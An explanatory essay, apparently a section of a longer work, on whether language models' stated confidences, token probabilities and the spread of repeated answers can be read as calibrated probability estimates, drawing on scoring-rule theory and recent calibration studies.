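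A *proper scoring rule* is any way of grading probabilities under which reporting one's real credence gives the best expected score. There are many, including the Brier score and the logarithmic score. The logarithmic score gives a stated probability $q$ a penalty of $-\log q$ if the statement is true and $-\log(1-q)$ if it is false, which closely resembles the penalty models receive in pretraining.

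### Do estimates have to obey the laws of probability?

De Finetti and the statistician Leonard Savage imagined a game in which a miser gets a dollar for putting numbers on a list of statements and then pays back her average Brier penalty. Suppose she gives 0.6 to "Fincher directed it" and 0.2 to "Fincher did not direct it", which breaks the rule that the two must add up to 1. She pays 10 cents if he directed it and 50 cents if he didn't. With 0.7 and 0.3 she would have paid 9 cents or 49 cents, a cent less in either case. De Finetti proved that whenever a set of numbers breaks the laws of probability, another set that obeys them has a lower penalty however things turn out.

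Joyce thought that losing money shows only that someone is imprudent, so his argument uses inaccuracy instead. If your credences break the laws of probability, he argues, some other set of credences is closer to the truth in every possible situation, so anyone who wants accurate estimates has a reason to obey the laws.

*What probability probably isn't* objects that this derivation rests on an implausible assumption with no evidence behind it, and that the laws of probability probably have nothing intrinsic to do with aiming at truth. The derivation does depend on how one measures inaccuracy, and with absolute error it would favour breaking the laws. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Accuracy and Veritist Accounts of Epistemic Utility for Credences* gives an example with three statements, exactly one of which is true. Credences of 1/3 in each obey the laws and have a total absolute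 error of 4/3, while credences of 0 in all three break the laws but have a total error of only 1.

Defenders reply that there are independent reasons to prefer proper scoring rules. One, which Joyce adapts from Allan Gibbard, is that people can't sensibly rely on their credences if they expect other credences to be more accurate. If accuracy were measured by absolute error, someone with a credence of 1/6 in each face of a fair die would be in this position, which counts against that measure.

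Another reply, by Williams and Pettigrew, starts from a remark by Frank Ramsey. He thought the best degree of confidence that a yellow toadstool is unwholesome would generally be the proportion of yellow toadstools that are unwholesome. So if someone has the same credence in three statements and two of them are true, a credence of 2/3 should score best. It does with squared error, but with absolute error the best credence is 1. Williams and Pettigrew show that, given two further assumptions, only proper scoring rules pass this test.

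These replies make the choice of squared error look less arbitrary, but a critic can still ask why matching a proportion should count as accuracy. Joyce considered a similar principle about proportions and judged it too close to the laws of probability to help prove them. Fitelson (2012) raises a separate problem in *Accuracy, Language Dependence, and Joyce's Argument for Probabilism*. It is based on David Miller's argument that the more accurate of two predictions can become the less accurate one when the same facts are described using different quantities.

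The dispute is about why credences should obey the laws of probability, so we can still grade a single percentage by its distance from the truth-value. Economists use scoring rules to encourage people to report honestly, while Joyce uses them to evaluate credences whether or not anyone is trying to score well. Researchers can apply them to a language model in both ways, by grading its percentages afterwards or by making the score part of its training.

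### Training models to estimate

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, did the second. They used *reinforcement learning*, in which a model produces many answers and training makes the ones with higher rewards more likely. The usual reward follows the right-or-wrong grading of most tests and ignores any stated confidence. Damani and colleagues subtracted the Brier penalty. If $c$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $q$ is the stated confidence, the reward is

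$$R = c - (q-c)^2$$

For an answer with probability $p$ of being right, the best confidence to state is still $p$. The expected reward is then $p - p(1-p) = p^2$, which rises with $p$, so the model should also choose the answer most likely to be right. In the *Fight Club* example, the expected reward is 0.38 for "Fincher, 62%" and 0.06 for "Tarantino, 25%".

Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, a model could get a perfect score by giving an answer sure to be wrong and stating a confidence of 0%. The logarithmic penalty can't replace the Brier penalty in this reward, even though both are proper. "Fincher, 62%" would then earn about −0.04 on average, while an answer sure to be wrong, given at 0%, would earn 0. Damani and colleagues prove that this problem arises because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

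They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions that require combining facts from two paragraphs. Each question came with eight paragraphs, but two thirds of the questions were missing one or both of the relevant ones, so the model often had good reason to be unsure. The model wrote out its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence from 0 to 1. For comparison, they trained a second copy with the usual right-or-wrong reward. To measure calibration error, they sorted answers into ten bands by stated confidence and averaged the gap between each band's confidence and its share of right answers.

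| Training | Accuracy, same kind of question | Calibration error | Accuracy, six other tests | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Reward with Brier penalty | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier penalty nearly eliminated the calibration error on familiar questions, with almost no loss of accuracy. On other tests the error was still 21 percentage points, though that was less than half the error of the model rewarded only for right answers. Most of the improvement came from the reward. When the model rewarded only for right answers was told to analyse its uncertainty, its error on familiar questions fell only from 37 to 34 percentage points. The model trained with the penalty had an error of 9 points even when it was told to skip the analysis.

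The case for calling a stated percentage an estimate of a truth-value is strongest when training rewarded the number for being close to that value.

Even with the penalty, a model may state only a few different confidence values. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) examined three small open models on mathematics problems. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 0.5, and wrong answers also tended to come with high confidence. They then trained one of the models, Qwen3-8B, with Damani and colleagues' reward. Its calibration error fell during training, but its stated confidence stayed clustered at a few high values. Its accuracy was 39.1% lower on a harder set of problems than on an easier set, while its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

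Their explanation is that reinforcement learning can reward a number only when the model produces it. Suppose a model's answers are right 62% of the time, and it states "95%" in 99 runs out of 100 and "60%" in the other. "60%" earns a higher reward but comes up too rarely for training to reinforce it much. In their simplified analysis, the push towards "60%" is about 25 times weaker than it would be if the model used the two numbers equally often.

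Wang, Luo and colleagues therefore added a stage before reinforcement learning that teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale. They had the model answer each question 50 times and scored each response 1 if it was right and 0 if it was wrong. They set the target confidence for each response halfway between its score and the share of right answers. If 62% of the answers are right, the target is 0.81 for a right response and 0.31 for a wrong one, so the average target across all 50 answers is still 0.62. They then trained the model on equal numbers of responses for each target value.

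With this extra stage, the calibration error after reinforcement learning was 0.09 instead of 0.14 on eight mathematics tests, and 0.18 instead of 0.31 on eight tests of general reasoning. Accuracy rose by almost two points on both sets of tests, and the confidence became slightly better at separating right answers from wrong ones. The original reward had still done more than shift a few favourite numbers. After training with that reward alone, a right answer on the mathematics tests received a higher confidence than a wrong one 82% of the time, compared with 72% for the untrained model.

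Other researchers have changed what they reward. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses confidence that the model states during its reasoning. *From Entropy to Calibrated Uncertainty* (2026) rewards a model for matching a calibrated target rather than whether one answer is true. The target is based on entropy, a measure of how spread out a distribution is. The stated confidence may still be an estimate, but of a different quantity.

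### Estimates for every answer at once

When a model gives one percentage for one answer, that percentage can easily fail to account for other possible answers. Damani and colleagues ran their trained model repeatedly on the same question and added up its confidence in the different answers it gave. The total was about 100% on familiar questions but more than 100% on unfamiliar ones. Only one answer could be right, so where the total exceeded 100%, at least some of the estimates must have been too high.

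Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, asked models to list all the possible answers and divide 100% among them. For open-ended questions, where no list could be complete, they added "None of the above". They took the answer with the highest percentage as the model's answer. They used three multiple-choice tests and two sets of open-ended questions to compare this method with asking for one answer and its confidence, and with asking for two guesses and a probability for each.

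GPT-4.1's calibration error on multiple-choice questions fell from 0.26 when it gave a single confidence to 0.18 with two guesses and 0.14 with a full distribution. On open-ended questions, the corresponding errors were 0.28, 0.19 and 0.10. Accuracy barely changed. The small model Qwen3-4B also improved, from 0.43 to 0.20 on multiple-choice questions and from 0.63 to 0.33 on open-ended ones, but errors that large still make its percentages poor estimates.

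Much of the benefit came from requiring the model's percentages to add up to 100%. Without that requirement, GPT-4.1's error on multiple-choice questions rose from 0.14 to 0.22. When the researchers then rescaled the percentages themselves, the error fell to 0.11, below the original 0.14. On open-ended questions, however, the rescaled percentages separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the model's own distribution did. The option "None of the above" mattered most for the small model, whose error on open-ended questions rose from 0.33 to 0.50 without it.

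The approach also worked with reinforcement learning. Wang, Ma and Liu trained Qwen3-4B with Damani and colleagues' reward, but gave a score of −1 to any distribution that did not add up to 100%. The model's calibration error was 0.18 on multiple-choice questions and 0.09 on open-ended ones, compared with 0.32 and 0.25 when it was trained to state a single confidence.

### What a model's estimate is worth in data

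Truth-values are unusual to estimate because they can only be 0 or 1. In *OpenEstimate*, Renda, Ross and colleagues (2025) tested models on ordinary quantities, such as the average weight of American adults who have diabetes and a certain level of mercury in their blood. They calculated 178 statistics from databases on jobs, company finance and health. Most of these combined randomly chosen conditions, so a model was unlikely to have seen the exact figure in training and had to estimate it from related knowledge.

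The models gave a distribution for each statistic, with a central value and a spread. Statisticians call this a *prior*, meaning what someone believes before seeing the data. Renda and colleagues compared the priors with estimates based on a few randomly chosen people, job postings or companies from the relevant group. They concluded that a model's prior was about as good as an estimate from five such data points.

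The results behind that average differed widely by subject. OpenAI's o4-mini came closer to the truth than an estimate from five data points for 74% of the health statistics, 51% of the financial ones and 37% of those about jobs. When the estimate used 30 data points, the model was closer for 38%, 51% and 9%, respectively. The financial result hardly depended on the amount of data, probably because a few very large companies can distort the average of a small sample.

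These comparisons use the mean of the model's distribution and its absolute distance from the truth. As with the bugs, absolute error favours the median, so this measure can penalize a model for an honest but lopsided distribution. Renda and colleagues also used a score that avoids this problem. For every number $x$, a distribution implies a probability that the true value is at most $x$, and the score adds up the Brier penalties for all these probabilities. On this measure, o4-mini's penalty was about the same as the penalty for five data points in finance, 17% higher in health and 142% higher in jobs, so five data points overstates what it knew about jobs.

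The stated spread was often misleading too. If a distribution is bell-shaped and well calibrated, about 80% of the true values should lie within 1.3 standard deviations of the centre. For the financial statistics, even the best models' distributions covered 80% only within three standard deviations. A wider spread indicated a larger error on the health questions, but not reliably in the other two subjects. Changing the temperature, the instructions or the way of asking for the distribution made little difference.

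A poor estimate can still be useful to someone who has a little data. Renda and colleagues combined o4-mini's priors with the same small samples and compared the results with estimates that started from no knowledge. With five data points, starting from the model's prior gave the better estimate about 70% of the time in all three subjects. With 30, starting from the prior was better 82% of the time for finance and 71% for jobs, but 50% for health, where it no longer helped.

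## Are token probabilities expectations about the world?

A model only sometimes writes a percentage, but the network computes a token probability for every word. In the *Fight Club* example, it gave "Fincher" 62%, which at a temperature of 1 is the chance that the software will write that name next. Many researchers also treat such a number as the chance that the answer is true. Wagner and Abend (2026) argue in *Express Your Doubts* that this is usually a mistake, because a token probability can have three different targets.

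### Three targets for one coin

Their example is a coin that lands heads more often than tails. Suppose it lands heads 60% of the time, but people who write about coin tosses mention heads 75% of the time. The right probability for "heads" then depends on what the model is supposed to do:

| Target | Probability of "heads" | Tosses called correctly |
|---|---|---|
| How often people write it | 75% | 55% |
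| How often it happens | 60% | 52% |
| Which reply is best | 100% | **60%** |

The last column applies when the software samples each call from the model's probabilities. A model whose token probabilities match the coin's calls heads on 60% of tosses and tails on 40%, so it is right $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 52\%$ of the time. Always calling heads is right 60% of the time. Calibrating a good predictor's token probabilities to the coin would therefore make its calls less accurate.

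This conflict depends on sampling. If the software always picked the most probable word, a model that gave "heads" a 60% probability would call every toss heads, and a user could still read the coin's real rate from the network's probabilities. Wagner and Abend note that a predictor can be a decision rule applied to a distribution. But people usually run language models by sampling, and reinforcement learning trains them on sampled answers, so the conflict matters in practice.

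### How training and prompts choose the target

Pretraining aims at what people write. If 75% of the relevant texts continue with "heads" and the network gives that word a probability of $q$, its average penalty is

$$-0.75\log q - 0.25\log(1-q)$$

This is lowest at $q = 0.75$. The logarithmic score is proper, so pretraining does favour honest probabilities, but they are probabilities of text.

Instruction tuning normally applies the same penalty to a collection of good replies, so it trains the model to match how often each reply occurs in that collection. If the replies come from people trying to call the toss correctly, nearly all of them will be "heads". The model can then learn to give "heads" a probability close to 100% without being rewarded for accuracy.

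Reinforcement learning rewards individual answers. With one point for a correct call, a model that says "heads" with probability $q$ can expect

$$0.6q + 0.4(1-q) = 0.4 + 0.2q$$

points, which is highest at $q = 1$. This is exactly 1 minus the expected absolute error of $q$. So rewarding right answers grades the token probability by absolute error, the measure under which the best report is a guess rather than an estimate. Developers often add a penalty for moving too far from the model's earlier distribution. In the coin example, that penalty would hold the probability somewhere between 75% and 100%, but nothing would pull it towards 60%.

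The right probability for a token also depends on the prompt. Wagner and Abend compare the unfinished sentence "The keys to the cabinet" with a prompt that quotes it and asks which word is most likely to follow. The probability of "are" after the unfinished sentence should match how often writers continue it that way. After the question, it should be close to 1 if "are" is the most common continuation, because "are" is then the right answer. Wagner and Abend argue that a gap between the two probabilities is not a defect, whereas an earlier study by Hu and Levy assumed that a perfect model would give the same probabilities in both cases.

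Even a model that has only been pretrained can treat a question as something to answer, especially after a few worked examples. To get the coin's real rate, one therefore has to avoid asking the model to call the toss. One option is to have it complete an unfinished report of a toss, but this works only if the training text reports tosses faithfully. The other, which Wagner and Abend recommend, is to ask the model to state the probability. The most accurate reply is then "60%", so accuracy and calibration no longer conflict.

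The difference between what people say and what is true also matters for questions that don't involve chance. Wagner and Abend cite a survey in which about 10% of American adults said the Earth is flat. A model that reproduced those answers would tell about one user in ten, without qualification, that the Earth is flat. A better reply would say it is round and, if relevant, that some people disagree.

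### Many strings, one answer

All three targets concern answers, but a network assigns probabilities to strings of tokens. Since one answer can have many wordings, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, add up the probabilities of all the strings that express it:

$$P(\text{answer} \mid q) = \sum_{s\ \text{expresses the answer}} P(s \mid q)$$

where $q$ is the question and $s$ is a complete reply. The most probable string may not express the most probable answer. Suppose the 62% for Fincher is split between "David Fincher" (24%), "Fincher" (22%) and "It was David Fincher" (16%), while all of Tarantino's 25% goes to "Quentin Tarantino". The top string names the wrong director, although the model is more than twice as likely to name the right one.

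In practice, researchers estimate the sum from sampled replies, but some replies don't fit into any group. Wagner and Abend ask what to do with "probably heads", which is neither the same answer as "heads" nor a different one. Multiple-choice tests largely avoid the problem because the whole answer can be a single letter.

A common shortcut for estimating a model's confidence is to average the probabilities of the tokens in one reply. Yuan, Ding and Vlachos (2025), in *Do Language Models Update their Forecasts with New Information?*, used this average as one measure of small models' confidence in their forecasts, and found that both the average and the models' stated confidence were poorly calibrated against the forecasts of people on the website Metaculus. *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026) averages the log probabilities of tokens over all the messages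 a model writes in a set of tasks, and treats the result as a confidence estimate.

Such an average measures how predictable the wording is. If the whole reply is "Fincher", with a probability of 0.62, the average is 0.62. If the model writes "The film was directed by Fincher", with 0.98 for each of the first five words and 0.62 for the name, the average is 0.92. The higher average doesn't reflect greater confidence about the director, and the full sentence has a probability of only 0.56.

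The average can still help to rank long pieces of reasoning, even though it is not the probability of anything. *Deep Think with Confidence* (2025) reports that a related average separates correct from incorrect reasoning well. *Is Token Confidence Just Chain Length?* (2026) found that much of what that method detects is the length of the reasoning. *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) uses only the least probable tokens, on the grounds that many of the others are generic, but its rankings hardly changed when it averaged over all tokens.

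### What later tuning does

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) made the effect of post-training (instruction tuning and preference alignment) on calibration widely known. OpenAI took questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice test covering 57 subjects, and compared the probability the model gave each answer letter with how often that letter was right. The pretrained model was highly calibrated, but its calibration was significantly worse after post-training.

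A model trained to predict text was probably calibrated about exam answers because, when a text includes an exam question with an answer, the answer is usually right, so what people write nearly matches what is true. Nakkiran and colleagues explain how the network's probabilities come to match how often its answers are right. Suppose the network gives 70% to its top answer on a group of questions, but that answer is right only 60% of the time. Lowering the 70% would reduce the training penalty, and pretraining should find such an easy improvement. The network can make this correction only if it can predict from the question alone how its own answers will be distributed.

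They tested this in more than 650 experiments on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters, adding up the probabilities of different wordings of the same answer. When pretrained models answered directly, in a word or a sentence, nearly all of them were well calibrated, including the smallest. Many models tuned after pretraining were overconfident.

Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of Mistral-7B. The pretrained version and one tuned on example replies were better calibrated than a third that had also been through *direct preference optimization* (DPO). DPO uses pairs of replies and raises the probability of the preferred one relative to the other. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026) point out in *Know When You're Wrong* that this rewards a wider gap between the two replies, whether or not the resulting probabilities match any frequency.

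Xie and colleagues also showed that further training can repair the damage to calibration. They tested Qwen3-4B, a small model that had already been through reinforcement learning, and measured the probabilities it gave to answer labels, or to "Yes" when it was asked whether its own answer was correct. The average calibration error on seven tasks was 0.163. Training on example replies for these tasks reduced it to 0.034, while more reinforcement learning or DPO on the same data made the probabilities less reliable. The original probabilities were miscalibrated but still informative, since a right answer received a higher probability than a wrong one about 81% of the time.

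Training on examples does not always help. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) followed the model family Tülu 3 through its training and found that this stage alone raised the share of confident errors from 0.28% to 1.16%. This is compatible with Xie and colleagues' result if the effect depends on the content of the examples. They used correct answers to the kinds of question they later tested, whereas a general collection of helpful replies may mostly teach a model to answer firmly.

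Wagner and Abend object to calling any of this damage. They argue that if later training aims at the best reply, token probabilities should exceed the chance of being right, and that calling this a calibration failure is a "category error". This explains well why the probabilities rise, but it doesn't justify every high probability. When a user asks for a random outcome, such as a die roll, a good reply should be random. *Certain but not Probable?* (Toney-Wails and Wails, 2025) compares token probabilities with the theoretical odds in such cases. In its illustration, a model replies "4" with a token probability of 0.92, which is far too high for a fair die or a shuffled deck.

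The argument also doesn't show that stated confidence is the better signal in practice. Bentegeac, Le Guellec and colleagues found that token probabilities predicted the accuracy of chatbots' answers to medical questions better than the confidence the chatbots expressed. Wagner and Abend accept that stated probabilities are often poorly calibrated, but they think ordinary training can correct this. To correct token probabilities, they say, developers would have to change the data or the training objective. Xie and colleagues made such a change, and their results show that token probabilities can be corrected, at least when the possible answers form a short list.

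### After the reasoning

Reasoning changes what the final token probability is about. Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, trained three small Qwen3 models on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge and on judging whether prompts were safe. They used 500 examples for each task. One version of each model learned to give the correct answer immediately. Another learned by reinforcement learning, with a reward for being right, and could reason first. These are the results for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters:

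| Training | Accuracy, everyday knowledge | Calibration error | Accuracy, safety | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 80.5% | 0.17 | 81.8% | 0.17 |
| Correct answers, no reasoning | 81.3% | **0.06** | 88.1% | **0.04** |
| Reinforcement learning, with reasoning | **83.8%** | 0.15 | **88.8%** | 0.11 |

Reinforcement learning gave the best accuracy, but nearly all its answers still had a probability close to 1. The calibration error fell mainly because more of those answers were right.

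Yaldiz and colleagues explain that the model's reasoning settles the answer before the model writes it, so the answer token only repeats it. They drew 64 responses to each question from the original models to see whether the reasoning in any of them led to a better calibrated probability, and concluded that there were no such responses for further training to reinforce through reinforcement learning.

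When one run ends with 0.99 on Fincher although other runs would name Tarantino, the 0.99 can still be an excellent expectation about the text, because people who have just written "so the director must be Fincher" hardly ever name someone else next. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this problem in a planned comparison of token probabilities and stated confidence. Once the reasoning had named an answer, the probabilities that followed were heavily biased.

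Removing the name from the trace would not be enough. According to *The Cost of Reasoning*, reasoning that clearly leads to an answer can raise that answer's probability without mentioning it. When traces did mention the answer, more mentions tended to go with a higher final probability, even for wrong answers.

Some of the model's uncertainty shows up before the final answer, at steps where the reasoning could have gone another way. *From token probabilities to calibrated confidence* (2026) compared ways of measuring confidence on mathematics questions. Scores that pooled token probabilities over the whole solution had lower calibration error than scores based on the answer alone for every model and question set, although some differences were within the margin of error.

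Developers can also train the final probability directly. Yaldiz and colleagues adjusted the answer token's probability as part of reinforcement learning, which reduced calibration error by up to 9 percentage points with about the same accuracy. The model still reasons first, but its final probability is now trained to track whether the answer is right.

### When the norm is about the world

A pretrained model learns to predict text, so its token probabilities, judged as expectations, should match the distribution of text. If writers write "heads" 75% of the time, the model should give "heads" 75%, even if the coin lands heads only 60% of the time. For a model whose final stage of training rewarded right answers, there may be no distribution to match. Its token probabilities then show how strongly it tends towards a reply, and it makes more sense to judge the replies than the probabilities.

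A pretrained model's probabilities can also be judged against the facts if the text it learned from reflects them. Wagner and Abend describe two ways this could happen. Writers might see each outcome and always report it faithfully, or they might not see it but know the true odds and pick their answers at random in the same proportions. The second is unlikely, since a writer who wants to be right would always name the most likely outcome. The first often fails too. Wagner and Abend cite a study that found language models biased towards describing bananas as green, presumably because people seldom write that a banana is yellow.

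The other way is to train the probabilities on true answers with a proper scoring rule, as Yaldiz and colleagues did with the version they trained to answer immediately. The training penalty was $-\log p$, where $p$ was the probability the model assigned to the correct answer. By that standard, assigning 0.9 to answers that were right only 60% of the time was a mistake.

On either route, the number has to cover every wording of the answer. It must also be taken before the model has reasoned its way to an answer, unless training has specifically calibrated the final token. If the 62% for Fincher meets these conditions, we can reasonably expect about 62% of answers with that probability to be true.

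## What does the spread of repeated answers show?

Nobody can list every wording of an answer and every reasoning trace that leads to it, but running the model many times on the same question samples from them. The share of runs that end with Fincher therefore estimates the total probability of that answer across all wordings and traces.

### Sampling, grouping and counting

Researchers sample several answers to a question, often ten, and sort them into groups with the same meaning. They then either take the share of answers in the largest group as the model's confidence or compute the *entropy* of the groups, which measures how spread out the answers are:

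$$H = -\sum_c p_c \ln p_c$$

Here $p_c$ is the probability of group $c$. The entropy is 0 when all the answers mean the same thing, and it grows as they spread across more groups.

Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2023), in *Semantic Uncertainty*, introduced this measure as *semantic entropy*. They illustrate it with two sets of answers to "What is the capital of France?":

| Answers and probabilities | Entropy of the wordings | Entropy of the meanings |
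|---|---|---|
| Paris 0.5, Rome 0.4, London 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.94 |
| Paris 0.5, It's Paris 0.4, London 0.1 | 0.94 | 0.33 |

Counting wordings makes the two cases look equally uncertain, although in the second the model gives Paris a probability of 90%.

Kuhn and colleagues grouped the answers with a small language model trained to recognise when one text implies another. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, given the question. The question is needed because "Paris" on its own implies nothing. When they checked 300 answers by hand, the grouping was right for 92.7% on one set of questions and 95.5% on another.

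They calculated each group's probability from token probabilities. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, added a version that only counts the answers in each group, so it also works on models whose developers withhold token probabilities. If a model answers Fincher in seven of ten runs, Tarantino in two and Coppola in one, the shares are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the entropy is 0.80.

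If the other three runs had all named Tarantino, the entropy would be 0.61, and if they had named three different directors, it would be 0.94. Fincher's share is 70% in all three cases. That share is a confidence in one answer, while the entropy measures how much the model's answers to the question vary. Entropy can rank questions by how likely the model is to get them wrong, but it can't be calibrated the way a percentage can, because it isn't a probability.

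The spread of repeated answers distinguishes right answers from wrong ones fairly well. In Kuhn and colleagues' tests on trivia, ten answers to a question had 1.9 different meanings on average when the model was right and 3.9 when it was wrong. Farquhar and colleagues measured semantic entropy, which is higher when the answers vary more in meaning. Across 30 combinations of models and question sets, a right answer had lower semantic entropy than a wrong one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for an entropy that ignored meaning. The models were small or older open ones, such as Llama 2.

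### Errors without spread, and spread without doubt

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch *confabulations*, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked for the target of the cancer drug sotorasib might name the right mutation in one run and a different one in the next. But a model that has learned a common misconception may repeat it every time, so its answers have an entropy of 0. Meyer and colleagues found unanimous mistakes of this kind on trivia questions. They also tried combining agreement between runs with stated confidence, and found no reliable improvement over stated confidence alone.

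Answers can also vary when the model has no relevant uncertainty. In one of Farquhar and colleagues' examples, a model gave a television service's launch date as 1998 in some runs and as 1 October 1998 in others. The method put these answers in different groups and wrongly flagged the answer as a confabulation.

Wang and Holmes (2024), in *On Subjective Uncertainty Quantification and Calibration in Natural Language Generation*, describe a more general case. Suppose a model always gives the same answer but supports it with different facts in each run. Hardly any two replies imply each other, so the semantic entropy is as high as if every run gave a different answer. Wang and Holmes therefore compare replies only by what matters for the task. For the *Fight Club* question that would be the director's name, so remarks about the film's budget would make no difference.

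### When frequencies match the facts

A large group of matching answers is more useful if its size also indicates how likely the answer is to be true. Nakkiran and colleagues sampled 50 answers to each question at a temperature of 1, grouped them by meaning, and defined the model's *semantic confidence* as the share of answers in the largest group. They call a model *semantically calibrated* if this share matches how often the largest group's answer is right. For example, among the questions where the largest group contains 70% of the answers, that group's answer should be right 70% of the time.

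Nobody trains models for this directly, but pretraining can produce it, because miscalibration raises the training penalty. If a favourite answer has 70% but is right only 60% of the time, moving it to 60% and scaling up the other answers changes the average penalty by

$$0.6\ln\frac{0.7}{0.6} + 0.4\ln\frac{0.3}{0.4} \approx -0.023$$

Nakkiran and colleagues prove that a model is semantically calibrated exactly when no adjustment of this kind would lower its penalty. They then assume that pretraining finds every such adjustment that the network can easily learn.

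The network must start making "Paris" answers less likely at the first token, which might be "Paris", "It's" or "The", so it has to predict its own answers from the question. Such a prediction is plausible for a simple factual question but not for a long calculation, because the model usually can't predict the result before working it out.

The researchers tested this part of the theory on pretrained Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. For each model, they trained a small add-on to predict the model's answers to school mathematics problems from the questions alone. Models whose answers the add-on could predict were well calibrated. The add-on did badly mainly when the models reasoned step by step, and calibration was also poor in those cases. The test therefore predicted calibration without any information about which answers were correct.

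The calibration errors of Qwen3-8B on harder mathematics problems show how much the training and the style of answer matter:

| Version | Short answer | Full sentence | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 |
| Tuned to follow instructions | 0.947 | 0.507 | 0.126 |

An error of 0.947 is possible only if the tuned model gave nearly the same answer in every run and was almost always wrong. That is extreme even for a tuned model; the highest error for Mixtral 8x7B, another open model, was 0.527 on the same problems. In theory, there is no reason to expect calibration from training that doesn't use a proper scoring rule, but tuning doesn't have to ruin calibration.

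Step-by-step reasoning made the pretrained models underconfident. On school mathematics, the most common answer was nearly always right, but it often had only a modest majority or less. Suppose the right answer turns up in 80% of runs and the mistakes are scattered. The most common answer is then right almost every time, so 80% is too low a confidence in it. But someone who runs the model once and accepts its answer has exactly an 80% chance of being right.

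### One sampled answer is a poor guess

So a frequency can be accurate about a single run and misleading about the majority, or the other way round. Suppose a model gives one answer a probability of 0.7 and another 0.3, and that these are also the chances that the answers are true. Always giving the likelier answer is right 70% of the time. Sampling is right only

$$0.7^2 + 0.3^2 = 58\%$$

of the time, for the same reason that sampled calls of a biased coin do worse than always calling heads. With the *Fight Club* probabilities of 62%, 25% and 13%, the figures would be 62% and 46%.

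Wang and Holmes point out that each way of answering needs its own measure of uncertainty. In the two-answer example, the risk of error is 30% for a system that always gives the more likely answer and 42% for one that gives a random sample. Those are the risks before the answer appears. Once a run has produced the less likely answer, that answer has a 70% chance of being wrong.

Suppose a friend is asked where Latif will go to law school. She writes the name of a school on each of 100 slips of paper, in proportion to her credences (38 for Yale, 30 for Harvard, 20 for Stanford and 12 for NYU), and reads out one slip drawn from a hat. She has a 12% chance of saying "NYU", although she thinks Yale is more than three times as likely. On Dorst and Mandelkern's theory, "NYU" would be a bad guess, because a guess can't leave out an answer more probable than one it includes. But if she draws many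 times, putting the slip back each time, anyone keeping count will learn roughly how likely she thinks each school is.

A model's runs work much the same way. Together, the answers give a good picture of a distribution, even though any one of them may be a poor guess. No single reply expresses that distribution, so a user who sees only "NYU" can't tell that it was an unlikely draw.

A few runs also give only a rough estimate. If a model has a 70% chance of giving an answer, the share of runs with that answer will typically be off by about 14 percentage points with ten runs and 6 points with fifty.

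The most common answer across runs can serve as the model's best guess, and Nakkiran and colleagues used it to score accuracy. Farquhar and colleagues instead measured the spread with ten answers sampled at a temperature of 1, then sampled another at 0.1 and treated it as the model's best answer. If two one-token answers have probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3 at a temperature of 1, a temperature of 0.1 produces the likelier one in about 9,998 of 10,000 runs.

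### Do the settings decide the result?

These frequencies are easy to change, which is a problem for anyone who wants to infer a model's credences from them. Keeling and Street argue that if a model has credences, they must be stored in the network. The person running the model chooses the temperature, so frequencies that change with it aren't reliable evidence of what the network contains.

The temperature is not the only such setting. *Top-k* sampling keeps only the $k$ most probable tokens, and *top-p* sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose combined probability passes a threshold $p$. In both cases the software rescales the remaining probabilities and draws from those. If each director's name is treated as a single token, the same network gives these frequencies in the long run:

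| Settings | Fincher | Tarantino | Coppola |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 1, all tokens | 62% | 25% | 13% |
| Temperature 0.5, all tokens | 83% | 13% | 4% |
| Temperature 2, all tokens | 48% | 30% | 22% |
| Temperature 1, top-p of 0.8 | 71% | 29% | 0% |
| Temperature 1, top-p of 0.6 | 100% | 0% | 0% |

With the last settings, a model that gives Fincher 62% looks completely certain.

Keeling and Street suggest a reply to their own objection: some settings are less arbitrary than others. Developers typically train a model at a temperature of 1, so sampling at 1 uses the probabilities that training adjusted. Top-p sampling with $p = 1$ removes no tokens, so it doesn't distort those probabilities. These settings give the first row of the table.

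Even so, they think something is missing. Showing that the settings don't distort a signal doesn't show that there is one. We would still need a reason to think that the share of runs in which a model gives an answer reflects its credence in that answer, if it has any. They leave open whether someone could supply such a reason.

Nakkiran and colleagues' theory explains why the answer frequencies of a pretrained model, sampled at a temperature of 1, should match how often its answers are right. This makes the frequencies worth consulting, but it doesn't make them credences, because the theory explains the match through the training penalty, without appealing to belief. The theory also doesn't cover models whose later training rewarded them for favouring one reply.

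The settings that best preserve the model's probabilities may not be the most useful for detecting errors. Kuhn and colleagues found that semantic entropy separated right from wrong trivia answers best at a temperature of 0.5. Higher temperatures gave more varied answers, which helps to reveal alternatives, while lower ones gave more accurate answers. Farquhar and colleagues used a temperature of 1 but cut off unlikely tokens with a top-p of 0.9 and a top-k of 50, and they report that the method was not particularly sensitive to such details. This suggests that the ranking of questions doesn't depend much on the exact settings, but it doesn't show that a share of 83% can be read as a credence of 83%.

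### Teaching a model to state the frequency

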